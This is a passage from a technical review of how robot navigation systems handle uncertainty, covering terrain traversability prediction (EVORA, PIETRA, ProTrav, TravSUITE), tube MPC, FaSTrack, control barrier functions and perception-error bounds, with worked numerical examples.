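where p₀ is the flat starting histogram, n₀ is its number of readings and p_net is the network's prediction. Suppose there are 20 bins and the network predicts a mean traction of 0.9. On familiar ground with n = 180, the prediction gets 90% of the weight and the combined mean is 0.86. On unfamiliar ground with n = 5, it gets 20% and the mean is 0.58. With no evidence at all, the histogram is flat, with a mean of 0.5 and a worst-40% average of 0.2. The imaginary collisions in the learned planner by Richter and colleagues had a similar effect.

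To plan, the software generates about a thousand random variations of the steering and speed commands. It simulates each variation using the worst-case average traction of every cell the vehicle crosses, and gives more weight to variations that reach the goal sooner. A more general method simulates every variation on many randomly drawn traction maps and averages the worst outcomes. In simulation, that method could replan only 15 times a second, while planners that did not draw maps could replan more than 50 times. Planning with the worst-case average traction assumes that lower traction always makes the outcome worse, which is reasonable for travel time but not for every task.

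### What the EVORA tests found

The first simulations used 40 maps with dirt and vegetation, each with five random draws of traction. Planning for the worst 40% of traction gave better success rates and times than planning for the mean or assuming no slip. But where vegetation was densest, a simpler planner succeeded most often by avoiding all vegetation. Planning with CVaR was faster but failed more often.

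More caution helped only up to a point. If the planner assumes very low traction, the simulated robot hardly moves within the planning horizon, so the planner cannot find a way round an obstacle and gets stuck. In the worked example, a robot with a traction of 0.2 and a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s would travel only 1.5 m in five seconds.

Cai and colleagues used another simulation to test the response to unfamiliar ground. They trained the system on data from one forest and tested it on a map of another, repeating each of two routes ten times for every confidence threshold. Avoiding low-confidence ground raised the success rate by up to 30% but made journeys slower. Adding a penalty for such ground worked better than setting its traction to zero, because the planner could find routes more easily. The usual benefit is probably smaller, since the researchers chose the two routes to expose unreliable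 predictions.

In hardware tests, a small car raced around an indoor track with artificial trees and turf, five times for each setting. When the new planner planned for the worst 80% of traction, it had the best time and no failures. Planning for the mean traction caused late turns and collisions. The sampled-map method mostly took the detour and sometimes stopped near obstacles. Outdoors, a four-legged robot walked through grass and bushes six times with each planner, and planning for the worst 90% of traction worked best.

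These settings are only mildly cautious. For the bushes in the worked example, the worst-80% average is 0.725, compared with a mean of 0.76. With five or six runs per setting, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from such a small change.

In a final test, the legged robot entered vegetation much taller than any in its five minutes of training. Without a penalty for unfamiliar ground, it got stuck and needed human help. With the penalty, it completed all six trips without help and took less time. This supports avoiding unfamiliar ground when an easy alternative exists, but the test didn't cover what to do when there is none. The system depends on identifying terrain types correctly, and Cai and colleagues warn that it may fail if light or season changes how the ground looks.

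### When every route is unfamiliar

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty about traction require different responses. Suppose a robot has crossed one type of bush hundreds of times and found traction values of 0.9 and 0.2, as in the worked example. More driving through such bushes will not remove this aleatoric uncertainty, so the planner should compare the likely delay with the time the shortcut saves. Now suppose the robot has trained only on flat ground and reaches a ramp. The network still outputs a histogram, but it may have nothing to do with ramps, so weighing its worst 40% would be false precision. The robot needs another source of information, such as a cautious trial or a physical rule, or it should avoid the ramp.

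A robot cannot always avoid unfamiliar ground. Its goal may lie beyond a band of tall bushes with one ramp through it, and both the bushes and the ramp may be unfamiliar. In that case, a planner that forbids unfamiliar ground finds no route. A planner that adds the same penalty to all unfamiliar ground finds routes, but has no good basis for choosing between the bushes and the ramp.

Cai, Queeney and colleagues (2024), in *PIETRA*, built an experiment around this problem. They kept most of the earlier design but replaced the flat starting histogram with one from simple physical rules. For plants, the rule is

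traction = (h_max − h) / h_max

where h is the height of the plants under a wheel and h_max is the height at which the robot can no longer move. With h_max at 20 cm, plants 5 cm high give a traction of 0.75 and plants 15 cm high give 0.25. A similar rule lowers traction on steeper dirt. Each of the four wheels contributes a quarter of the histogram, and the software mixes in some of the flat histogram because the rules are rough. It also predicts how far the robot will tilt from the ground heights under its wheels.

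The formula for combining the histograms stays the same. The network's evidence outweighs the rules on familiar ground but shrinks on unfamiliar ground, where the rules outweigh it. Training also penalises the network for departing too far from the rules.

In simulation, the researchers trained the models on the smoother half of the training terrain and tested them on much rougher ground. The table gives the prediction error for traction and tilt, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one.

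| Method | Familiar ground | Unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| *PIETRA* | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| *EVORA* | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Plain network | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Physical rules alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Flat histogram | 4.34 | 4.35 |

On unfamiliar ground, *EVORA* did worse than a plain network because it is designed to shift its predictions towards the flat histogram. Most of the improvement came from using the rules to set a new starting histogram. That change alone cut *EVORA*'s error on unfamiliar ground from 3.35 to 2.87, while adding only the training penalty cut it to 3.32.

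In simulated drives, the system also did better when it could cross unfamiliar ground than when it had to avoid it. This is compatible with the earlier forest result, because avoidance helps when the planner would otherwise rely on an unreliable prediction, but is needlessly cautious when the planner has a reasonable rule to fall back on.

The hardware test used a small car that had trained for 10 minutes on flat concrete and turf. It then had to get past artificial bushes or over a skateboard ramp, 20 times with each method. The new system was the fastest and failed once, compared with three failures for *EVORA* and four for the physical rules alone. It drove through short bushes and took the ramp when the bushes were tall. *EVORA* failed each time by leaving the 9.6 by 8 m test area, which was more likely because it turned widely to avoid unfamiliar terrain. Outdoors, those wide turns might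 only have made it slower. With 20 runs per method, one failure is also not clearly better than three.

The rules alone did badly for a different reason. They set traction to 1 on flat concrete because it has no slope, but the real car had less traction than that. The learned model corrected this because its training data included concrete.

### ProTrav: many possible surfaces instead of one

Both learned systems treat the measured ground heights as exact, and Cai and colleagues name uncertain sensing as a remaining problem for *PIETRA*. *ProTrav*, from October 2026, focuses on this problem. It fits the lidar points with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every location a mean height, a variance and a covariance with every other location.

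Many planners then compute slopes from the mean heights, which can hide steep ground. Suppose the ground 20 cm ahead is equally likely to be 10 cm higher or 10 cm lower. The mean surface is flat, but both possible surfaces have a slope of 27 degrees. Zuo and colleagues instead draw many complete surfaces from the Gaussian process, compute the slope, roughness and step height of each, and then average the results.

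The samples must preserve the covariance between neighbouring cells. If two neighbouring heights each have a standard deviation of 10 cm and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14 cm. For cells 20 cm apart, that is a slope of 35 degrees, so smooth ground would look like rubble. If the errors have a correlation of 0.98, the difference has a standard deviation of only 2 cm, or a slope of about 6 degrees. Correlated errors also kept the distance to the rock accurate in the localisation example.

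For each sampled surface, the software divides slope, roughness and step height by the robot's limits and combines them into a weighted score g. The cost is 2g³ / (1 + g³), so ground at half the robot's limits costs 0.22 and ground at the limits costs 1. The planner then uses

risk = mean cost + 1.645 × standard deviation of the cost

The factor 1.645 would cover 95% of cases if the costs followed a bell curve, which they generally don't.

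In the clearest test, a simulated robot drove near a cliff whose edge was partly out of view. The robot made ten attempts with each method from each of two starting points, and the table gives the number of successes.

| Method | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surface, older planner | 1 | 1 |
| Mean surface, same planner as *ProTrav* | 2 | 0 |
| Sampled surfaces, mean cost only | 8 | 0 |
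| Sampled surfaces, mean + 0.842 standard deviations | 8 | 2 |
| Sampled surfaces, mean + 1.645 standard deviations | 9 | 9 |

When the robot began at the first starting point, sampling the surfaces alone prevented most falls. From the second, it fell every time unless the planner also penalised the spread. Both parts of the method therefore matter, although someone had to choose the right multiplier for the penalty.

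On simulated mountain terrain, the new method reached the goal every time, while the older planner succeeded in at most 40% of attempts on any route. But Zuo and colleagues' planner also succeeded every time with the mean surface, so the sampled surfaces did not cause that improvement. The sampled surfaces mostly reduced tilting, and on one route the largest forward or backward tilt fell from 37 degrees to 11.

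On the real robot, the system went around the mound in three normal trials and drove a course of about 125 m. These runs did not compare it with another method. Because the system samples only shapes, even a perfect Gaussian process would have scored the loose soil as a firm slope.

### Learning from experience

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) learns costs from about four hours of expert driving in all four seasons. Its network infers which ground the drivers preferred and outputs a distribution over possible costs for each cell. The network also fills in parts of the map that the sensors have not yet observed, which it learned to do from recordings in which the vehicle later observed the missing parts. The planner uses CVaR with a fraction that depends on speed, so it is more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when the vehicle is making little progress.

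A full-size all-terrain vehicle drove a snowy 1.4 km course with several versions of the system. With CVaR, it had no collisions and needed one human intervention, at an average of 4.49 m/s. The same network without CVaR had two collisions, both requiring intervention, at 4.79 m/s. Only the version with CVaR avoided every man-made obstacle, including traffic cones, which were missing from the training data. With one run reported for each version, the results demonstrate the method more than they measure its effect. They also don't establish that the vehicle will detect other new objects. The system has no separate estimate of unfamiliarity, and it avoided the cones because their predicted costs happened to be spread widely enough.

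Two papers from September 2026 describe ways for a robot to keep learning after its initial training. Continued training can make the robot forget earlier terrain, because updates for new terrain overwrite what its network learned before. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, reduce this forgetting on a wheeled robot without storing old recordings. An ensemble predicts traction from the terrain under each wheel and the robot's speed. A second network learns to generate plausible examples of past terrain, and the previous version of the ensemble predicts the traction for each one. The robot then trains on these examples together with its new data.

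The old model labels the generated examples used to train the next version, so its errors can carry over. Lee and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty of each generated example and use the more reliable ones to update the generator. In real-world tests, the robot adapted to a series of environments and kept much of its performance on earlier ones.

Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, train a network on a four-legged robot's individual footsteps. The software pairs each step with an image taken up to five seconds earlier. From these images, the network learns to predict five results: how far the foot slips, how much load the ground carries, the ratio of sideways to vertical force, the energy used, and how quickly the load builds up on landing. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction,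 using an evidential output. On the real robot, intervals meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 71% and 85%, which is reasonably good calibration on terrain from the training set.

To limit forgetting, the robot trains a copy of its network on new and stored steps. The copy replaces the working version only if it does better on recent steps and its error measure on a fixed set of old steps rises by no more than 0.15%. In a recorded test, a network that had trained only on a laboratory floor learned from 951 steps on artificial grass and two kinds of foam. Its error measure on the old set rose by 0.61% with the check on old steps and by 0.79% without it.

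The paper's abstract reports this as a 23.1% reduction, but both figures are small and come from the same old steps used to decide which updates to accept. On separate floor data, the difference was smaller, with rises of 0.80% and 0.92%. The robot also learned little about the new surfaces, where its average error fell by about 1.7% with either method. There was little forgetting to prevent, so a longer sequence of more varied ground would be a better test.

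### What each system needs beforehand

The systems differ most in what they require before they reach new ground and in what they do there.

| System | Needed beforehand | Response to unfamiliar or uncertain ground |
|---|---|---|
| *STEP* | Hand-set limits for slopes, steps and other hazards | Raises the cost, then accepts more risk if trapped |
| *EVORA* | 5 to 10 minutes of driving and a way to recognise terrain types | Avoids it where possible |
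| *PIETRA* | 10 minutes of flat driving, terrain types and physical rules | Falls back on the rules |
| *ProTrav* | Hand-set limits for slope, roughness and steps | Raises the cost where heights are uncertain |
| *TravSUITE* | About four hours of expert driving | Raises the cost where predictions are spread out |
| Lee and colleagues | Driving data from a first environment | Updates its traction model with new driving data |
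| Bricarello and colleagues | Steps on at least one surface | Lowers the score, then learns from new steps |

The mound of loose soil would be difficult for most of these systems. The slope rule in *PIETRA* is the same for concrete, a skateboard ramp and soil, so if the soil were unfamiliar, it would predict the same traction as on an equally steep ramp. *EVORA* could predict the poor grip only if someone had already driven the robot on similar soil and the system's terrain types distinguished that soil from firm dirt. The robots that learn from experience could discover the problem without help, but only by driving or stepping on the soil, which is riskier than testing foam because the soil could trap them.

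## Uncertainty in steering and speed control

Every vehicle strays somewhat from its planned path, and a robot climbing loose soil strays more than a vehicle on a road. To keep this deviation small, the controller compares the planned trajectory many times a second with the latest estimate of the vehicle's position, heading and speed.

A vehicle's steering and speed controller has to handle three kinds of error. Disturbances, such as gusts of wind or ruts, push the vehicle sideways. The model that predicts how the vehicle moves at a given steering angle is imperfect, for example because it leaves out worn tyres or a heavy load. The position estimate can also be wrong. Feedback corrects for disturbances and model errors once their effects appear in the position estimate, but it cannot detect an error in the estimate itself.

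### A tube around the planned path

Let e be a car's sideways distance from its path. At each step, the controller steers back by 0.4 of that distance, while disturbances and model errors together add w, which is at most 0.05 m in either direction:

e_next = e − 0.4e + w = 0.6e + w

In the worst case, every push is 0.05 m in the same direction. The distance then grows from zero to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.098 m, and approaches the value b that another such step would leave unchanged:

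b = 0.6b + 0.05, so b = 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 m

A car that starts within 0.125 m of its path therefore stays within 0.125 m of it. This limit is called the tracking error bound, and the strip it defines around the path is called the tube.

Now suppose the position estimate is also wrong by n, which is at most 0.1 m. The controller responds to the measured distance, e + n:

e_next = e − 0.4(e + n) + w = 0.6e − 0.4n + w

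The perception error adds as much as 0.04 m per step, so the tube grows to (0.05 + 0.04)/0.4 = 0.225 m. For a feedback gain k between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.05/k + 0.1, so raising the gain to 1 reduces it only to 0.15 m. The 0.1 m term remains because the controller corrects the car's position using an estimate that can be 0.1 m off.

If the planner doesn't account for the perception error, it may leave only 0.125 m between the car and a parked van. If the estimate is 0.1 m off and the wind pushes the car towards the van at the full 0.05 m per step, the car is 0.09 m off its path after one step and 0.144 m after two, so it hits the van. The measured distance from the path is then only 0.044 m. Even a steady push of just over 0.01 m per step would eventually cause a collision. With the correct margin, a car 2 m wide needs a gap of 2.45 m instead of 2.25 m.

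### Tube model predictive control

Tube model predictive control builds this margin into the planning. *Performance Analysis of Adaptive Dynamic Tube MPC* (2020) describes how it divides the work. One part computes a nominal trajectory, which is the path of an imaginary vehicle without disturbances. An ancillary controller then steers the real vehicle back towards it:

command = nominal command + correction for the distance from the nominal trajectory

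Engineers calculate the tube in advance and tighten the planner's limits until the whole tube fits within the real limits. For planning, they enlarge the obstacles and reserve part of the steering range for corrections. In the worked example, the measured distance can reach 0.325 m, so a correction can reach 0.13 m per step. If the car can move at most 0.3 m sideways per step, the planner can use only 0.17 m.

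Unlike stochastic model predictive control, tube model predictive control allows no chance of breaking a limit as long as disturbances stay within their assumed bounds. *Remote Tube-based MPC for Tracking Over Lossy Networks* (2024) notes that the tube's width depends on the choice of ancillary controller. In *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons* (2026), each vehicle has its own tube, and the bound on the model error varies with the vehicle's state.

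### FaSTrack's precomputed bound

The one-line calculation for the car does not work for a drone, which must tilt before it can change direction. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for such vehicles, and a longer paper of the same name (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended it. The planner treats the drone as something simpler, such as a point that can change its velocity instantly, while a second model describes the drone's motion more realistically.

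The method models tracking as a pursuit game between the two models. The realistic model's control minimizes the distance between them, while the simple model's control and the wind maximize it. Solving the game gives the largest distance that can occur from each starting position, and the smallest of these values becomes the tracking error bound. The solution also gives the best control action for every relative position, and the vehicle stores these actions in a table.

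The calculation does not involve obstacles or a particular path, so engineers can finish it before the vehicle enters an unknown environment. During the drive, the software enlarges each detected obstacle by the bound and plans with the simple model. Near the edge of the tube, the vehicle must use the stored action. Elsewhere it can use any controller, such as one that gives a smoother ride.

In simulation, a car's tracking error stayed below about 77% of its bound. A drone stayed within its bound of 0.9 m even in the worst wind the method allowed for. That bound is wide for a drone whose planned speed was at most 0.5 m/s along each axis, partly because the game allows the planned velocity to reverse at the worst possible moment, which a sensible planner would rarely do. For another drone, the game had no fixed limit, so the bound grew with time. Using the growing bound instead of its largest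 value shortened the flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

Computing the bound for the car's five-variable model took about 23 hours, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the limit for this technique. They also assume perfect sensing and an exact model of the real vehicle. The tube would have to be wider to allow for perception error, as in the worked example. The sensors must detect obstacles at least as far away as the bound plus the distance planned in one step. If the simple model cannot stop instantly, the planner also needs a stopping rule, such as the fallback trajectory in *FASTER*.

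### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function checks each command before the vehicle carries it out, whichever planner or network produced it. Engineers define a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and require

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero. If a command breaks this condition, a filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies it.

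Suppose a small robot drives towards a wall at speed v and can change its speed almost instantly. If h is the distance d to the wall, the condition becomes v ≤ α·d. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. A car that needs time to brake would need an h that includes its stopping distance.

If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, the filter still permits 0.25 m/s when the robot touches the wall. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for such errors. If ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state, the condition becomes

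(dh/dt at the estimated state) − ε · (c₁ + c₂ · |u|) ≥ −α · h(estimated state)

The constants c₁ and c₂ reflect how quickly the terms of the original condition change with the state, and |u| is the size of the command. Large commands need a larger margin when their effect depends on a state the vehicle can only estimate. For the robot, c₂ is zero and the rule simplifies to v ≤ α·(measured distance − ε), so the robot stops at or before the wall.

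When perception is poor and ε is therefore large, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers then often let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this may no longer keep the vehicle safe.

In a simulation, a Segway had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the Segway left the safe region under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. In that run, however, the largest error with the robust filter was 0.201, above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. This shows that a bound estimated from data can be too small.

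### Perception errors away from the training data

A fixed limit on perception error is unrealistic because the error depends on where the vehicle goes. If a network has trained on images from the middle of a lane, its error may grow as the car drifts sideways, and the larger error may make the car drift further. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which both the error and the drift stay bounded.

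They assume that, within some radius of the training data,

perception error ≤ R + S · (distance from the nearest training state)

where R is the largest error on the training data and S is the rate at which the error can grow. They estimate S from additional images taken densely around each training point. Their vehicle also has known, linear dynamics, so they can calculate how its controller responds to errors:

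distance from the training states ≤ D + Φ · (largest perception error)

D is the largest distance with perfect perception, and Φ is the controller's sensitivity to perception error. Combining the two inequalities gives

perception error ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − S·Φ)

This holds if S·Φ is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius where the assumption applies. The printed theorem omits the S in front of D, but the steps of its proof lead to the version above.

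In the worked example, D is 0.125 m. Φ is 1, because a constant perception error displaces the car by the same amount. If the network is accurate to 1 cm on the path itself, the results are:

| Growth of the error per metre off the path, S | Largest perception error | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 m | 0.135 m |
| 0.4 | 0.10 m | 0.225 m |
| 0.8 | 0.55 m | 0.675 m |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

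A network that performs very well on its training path can therefore still be unsafe to steer by. Dean and colleagues also construct systems that become unstable when S·Φ reaches 1, so the condition cannot be loosened in general.

The method was tested with dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. A network trained on about 30,000 images estimated the vehicle's position as it followed a repeated route. In 200 runs, the robust controller kept the vehicle near the network's training data, while standard controllers steered away from it until perception and control failed. One of these, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, can safely ignore the spread of the errors only when its actions do not affect that spread. The test demonstrates the mechanism well, but the simulated vehicle was a point whose acceleration the controller set directly, which is much easier to steer than a car.

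### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A worst-case limit of 0.1 m covers a constant error of 0.1 m as well as one that changes at every step. Engineers who find the resulting tube too wide may use statistics instead, but then they need to know how the errors are related. If the disturbances and perception errors in the worked example are independent at every step and spread evenly over their ranges, the car's distance from its path has a standard deviation of 4.6 cm, and the car rarely exceeds a margin of three standard deviations, or 0.14 m. But if a misaligned camera causes a constant error of 0.1 m, the car exceeds that margin on one side about 14% of the time.

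In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025) represent a camera's error as a bounded region that need not be centred on zero, rather than as a Gaussian bell curve. They set separate bounds on the difference between the true and estimated positions and on the difference between the estimated and planned positions, and the planner leaves room for both. In simulation and on a small wheeled robot, this method controlled the vehicle better than designs that assumed Gaussian noise. However, they justify the region's size only near an operating point where training images are plentiful.

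Another approach is to estimate a constant disturbance and cancel it. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) does this for a simulated car that takes tight curves at about 20 m/s with a single camera. A Kalman filter compares the car's predicted and measured motion and attributes any persistent difference to a disturbance, such as the curve of the road. The controller then computes the steering that keeps the car in the middle of the lane despite that disturbance. This corrects a problem with Lee's earlier method, *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which let the car settle off the ideal line in curves.

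A constant camera error would remain, because Lee's model applies the disturbance to the car's motion, not to the camera's measurements. If the camera misplaced the middle of the lane by 0.1 m, the car would settle 0.1 m from the true middle while measuring no error. The filter also uses a fixed noise setting for the camera, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 3 mm. Lee measures the perception network's uncertainty in unfamiliar simulated scenes, but the noise setting does not change with that uncertainty.

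### Missed detections

A bound on position error applies only when there is a position estimate. If the camera loses the lane in the worked example, the controller cannot correct the car's course, and the car's distance from its path can grow by 0.05 m at every step. If the car starts at the edge of the 0.225 m tube, five missed frames in a row could put it 0.475 m off its path.

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model missed detections as a Markov chain that switches randomly between "detected" and "missed" at fixed average rates. Gaussian noise affects the measurements in both states. Their example is a car that should stay 5 m behind another. While the detector works, the controller responds to errors in both distance and relative speed. During a miss, it ignores distance and responds only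 to a noisier estimate of relative speed.

This controller was compared with a rule-based one, a learned one and a standard model of human driving, using 500 simulated runs for each. When misses took up 11% of the time on average, all four controllers settled behind the other car. When misses took up 43% of the time and the other car changed speed, only the new controller settled behind it. The others became unstable, and some runs ended in collisions.

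The guarantee limits only the average squared error, so it is weaker than a tube. An average of 1 m² allows an error of 5 m, the entire gap, in up to 4% of cases. Yan and colleagues leave out constant errors and assume that engineers know the miss rates and noise levels in advance, although these change with weather and light. The controller must also be able to identify a miss as it happens, which is impossible if the detector has never found the other car.

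### Delay

Old measurements make a controller correct for where the vehicle was. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* lists drifting synchronisation between sensors as one of the limits on deployment. In the worked example, delay widens the tube even if every measurement is as accurate as before:

| Age of the measurement | Tube with plain feedback | Tube with prediction |
|---|---|---|
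| 0 steps | 0.225 m | 0.225 m |
| 1 step | 0.29 m | 0.28 m |
| 2 steps | 0.67 m | 0.33 m |

With prediction, the controller adds the corrections it has made since the measurement, so it does not make the same correction twice. It still cannot account for disturbances that occurred after the measurement, and it needs accurate timestamps to determine which corrections to add. Raising the gain narrows the tube when there is no delay, but can be dangerous when there is one. At a gain of 1 and a delay of one step, feedback without prediction makes the car swing from side to side without settling.

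### Conflicting commands

Even a good description of uncertainty helps little if the controller averages it away. When the drone from the opening section detects two gates at once, some of its 160 proposed commands may point left and others right, and their average may send it between the gates. Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022), in *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, compared averaging with a rule that chooses the control network whose output depends least on how the drone interprets the image. They moved the gates at random and counted how many of 32 the drone passed:

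| Method | Smaller shifts | Larger shifts |
|---|---|---|
| One interpretation, one control network | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| 160 commands, averaged | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| 160 commands, one network selected | 28.9 | 23.1 |

Selecting a network helped much more than computing the spread did. But the selection rule also used the lowest predicted forward speed, so some of the improvement may have come from flying more slowly.

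### Passing control limits back to the planner

The planner needs up-to-date limits from both perception and the controller. Suppose rain doubles the largest camera error in the worked example to 0.2 m. The tube grows to 0.325 m and the car needs a gap of 2.65 m. Corrections can now reach 0.21 m per step, which leaves the planner only 0.09 m of the car's 0.3 m steering range. It must plan gentler turns, usually at a lower speed. If it keeps using its old limit of 0.17 m, the controller may run out of steering when it needs a full correction, and the calculation behind the tube no longer holds. Low traction also reduces the steering range available to the planner.

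The controller can also check whether the assumed limits are plausible. With the original errors and no delay, the measured distances should satisfy

measured distance at the next step − 0.6 · (measured distance now) = w + n_next − n

If the assumptions hold, the right-hand side is at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25 m. If it is larger, at least one assumption is wrong, and the planner should widen its margins or slow down. A smaller value is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because a constant perception error cancels out of the formula. To detect such an error, the vehicle needs a second source of position that does not share it.

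### Which bounds hold in a new environment

*FaSTrack* needs no map, so its bound holds for any arrangement of stationary obstacles that the vehicle can detect in time. The calculation assumes a maximum wind speed, so the bound is not guaranteed in stronger wind. Ice, a heavier load or a damaged rotor could also invalidate it by changing the vehicle.

Limits on perception error transfer less easily to new conditions. The guarantee by Dean, Matni and colleagues accounts for how far the vehicle's state is from its training states, but not for changes in scenery. In fog, a car exactly on its training path could still get a very inaccurate position estimate. The miss rates used by Yan and colleagues would also have to be measured again. A control barrier function can keep the same formula in a new city, but it needs a new value of ε.

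For the car in the worked example, engineers could keep the 0.125 m tube if the new roads and winds are similar, but they would have to measure the 0.1 m perception limit again. Conformal prediction can turn new measurements into a probabilistic limit if a test vehicle also records its true position. Without such measurements, the car can drive more slowly. This usually reduces how far it drifts between corrections, but it does not reduce a constant error in the camera's estimate of the lane.
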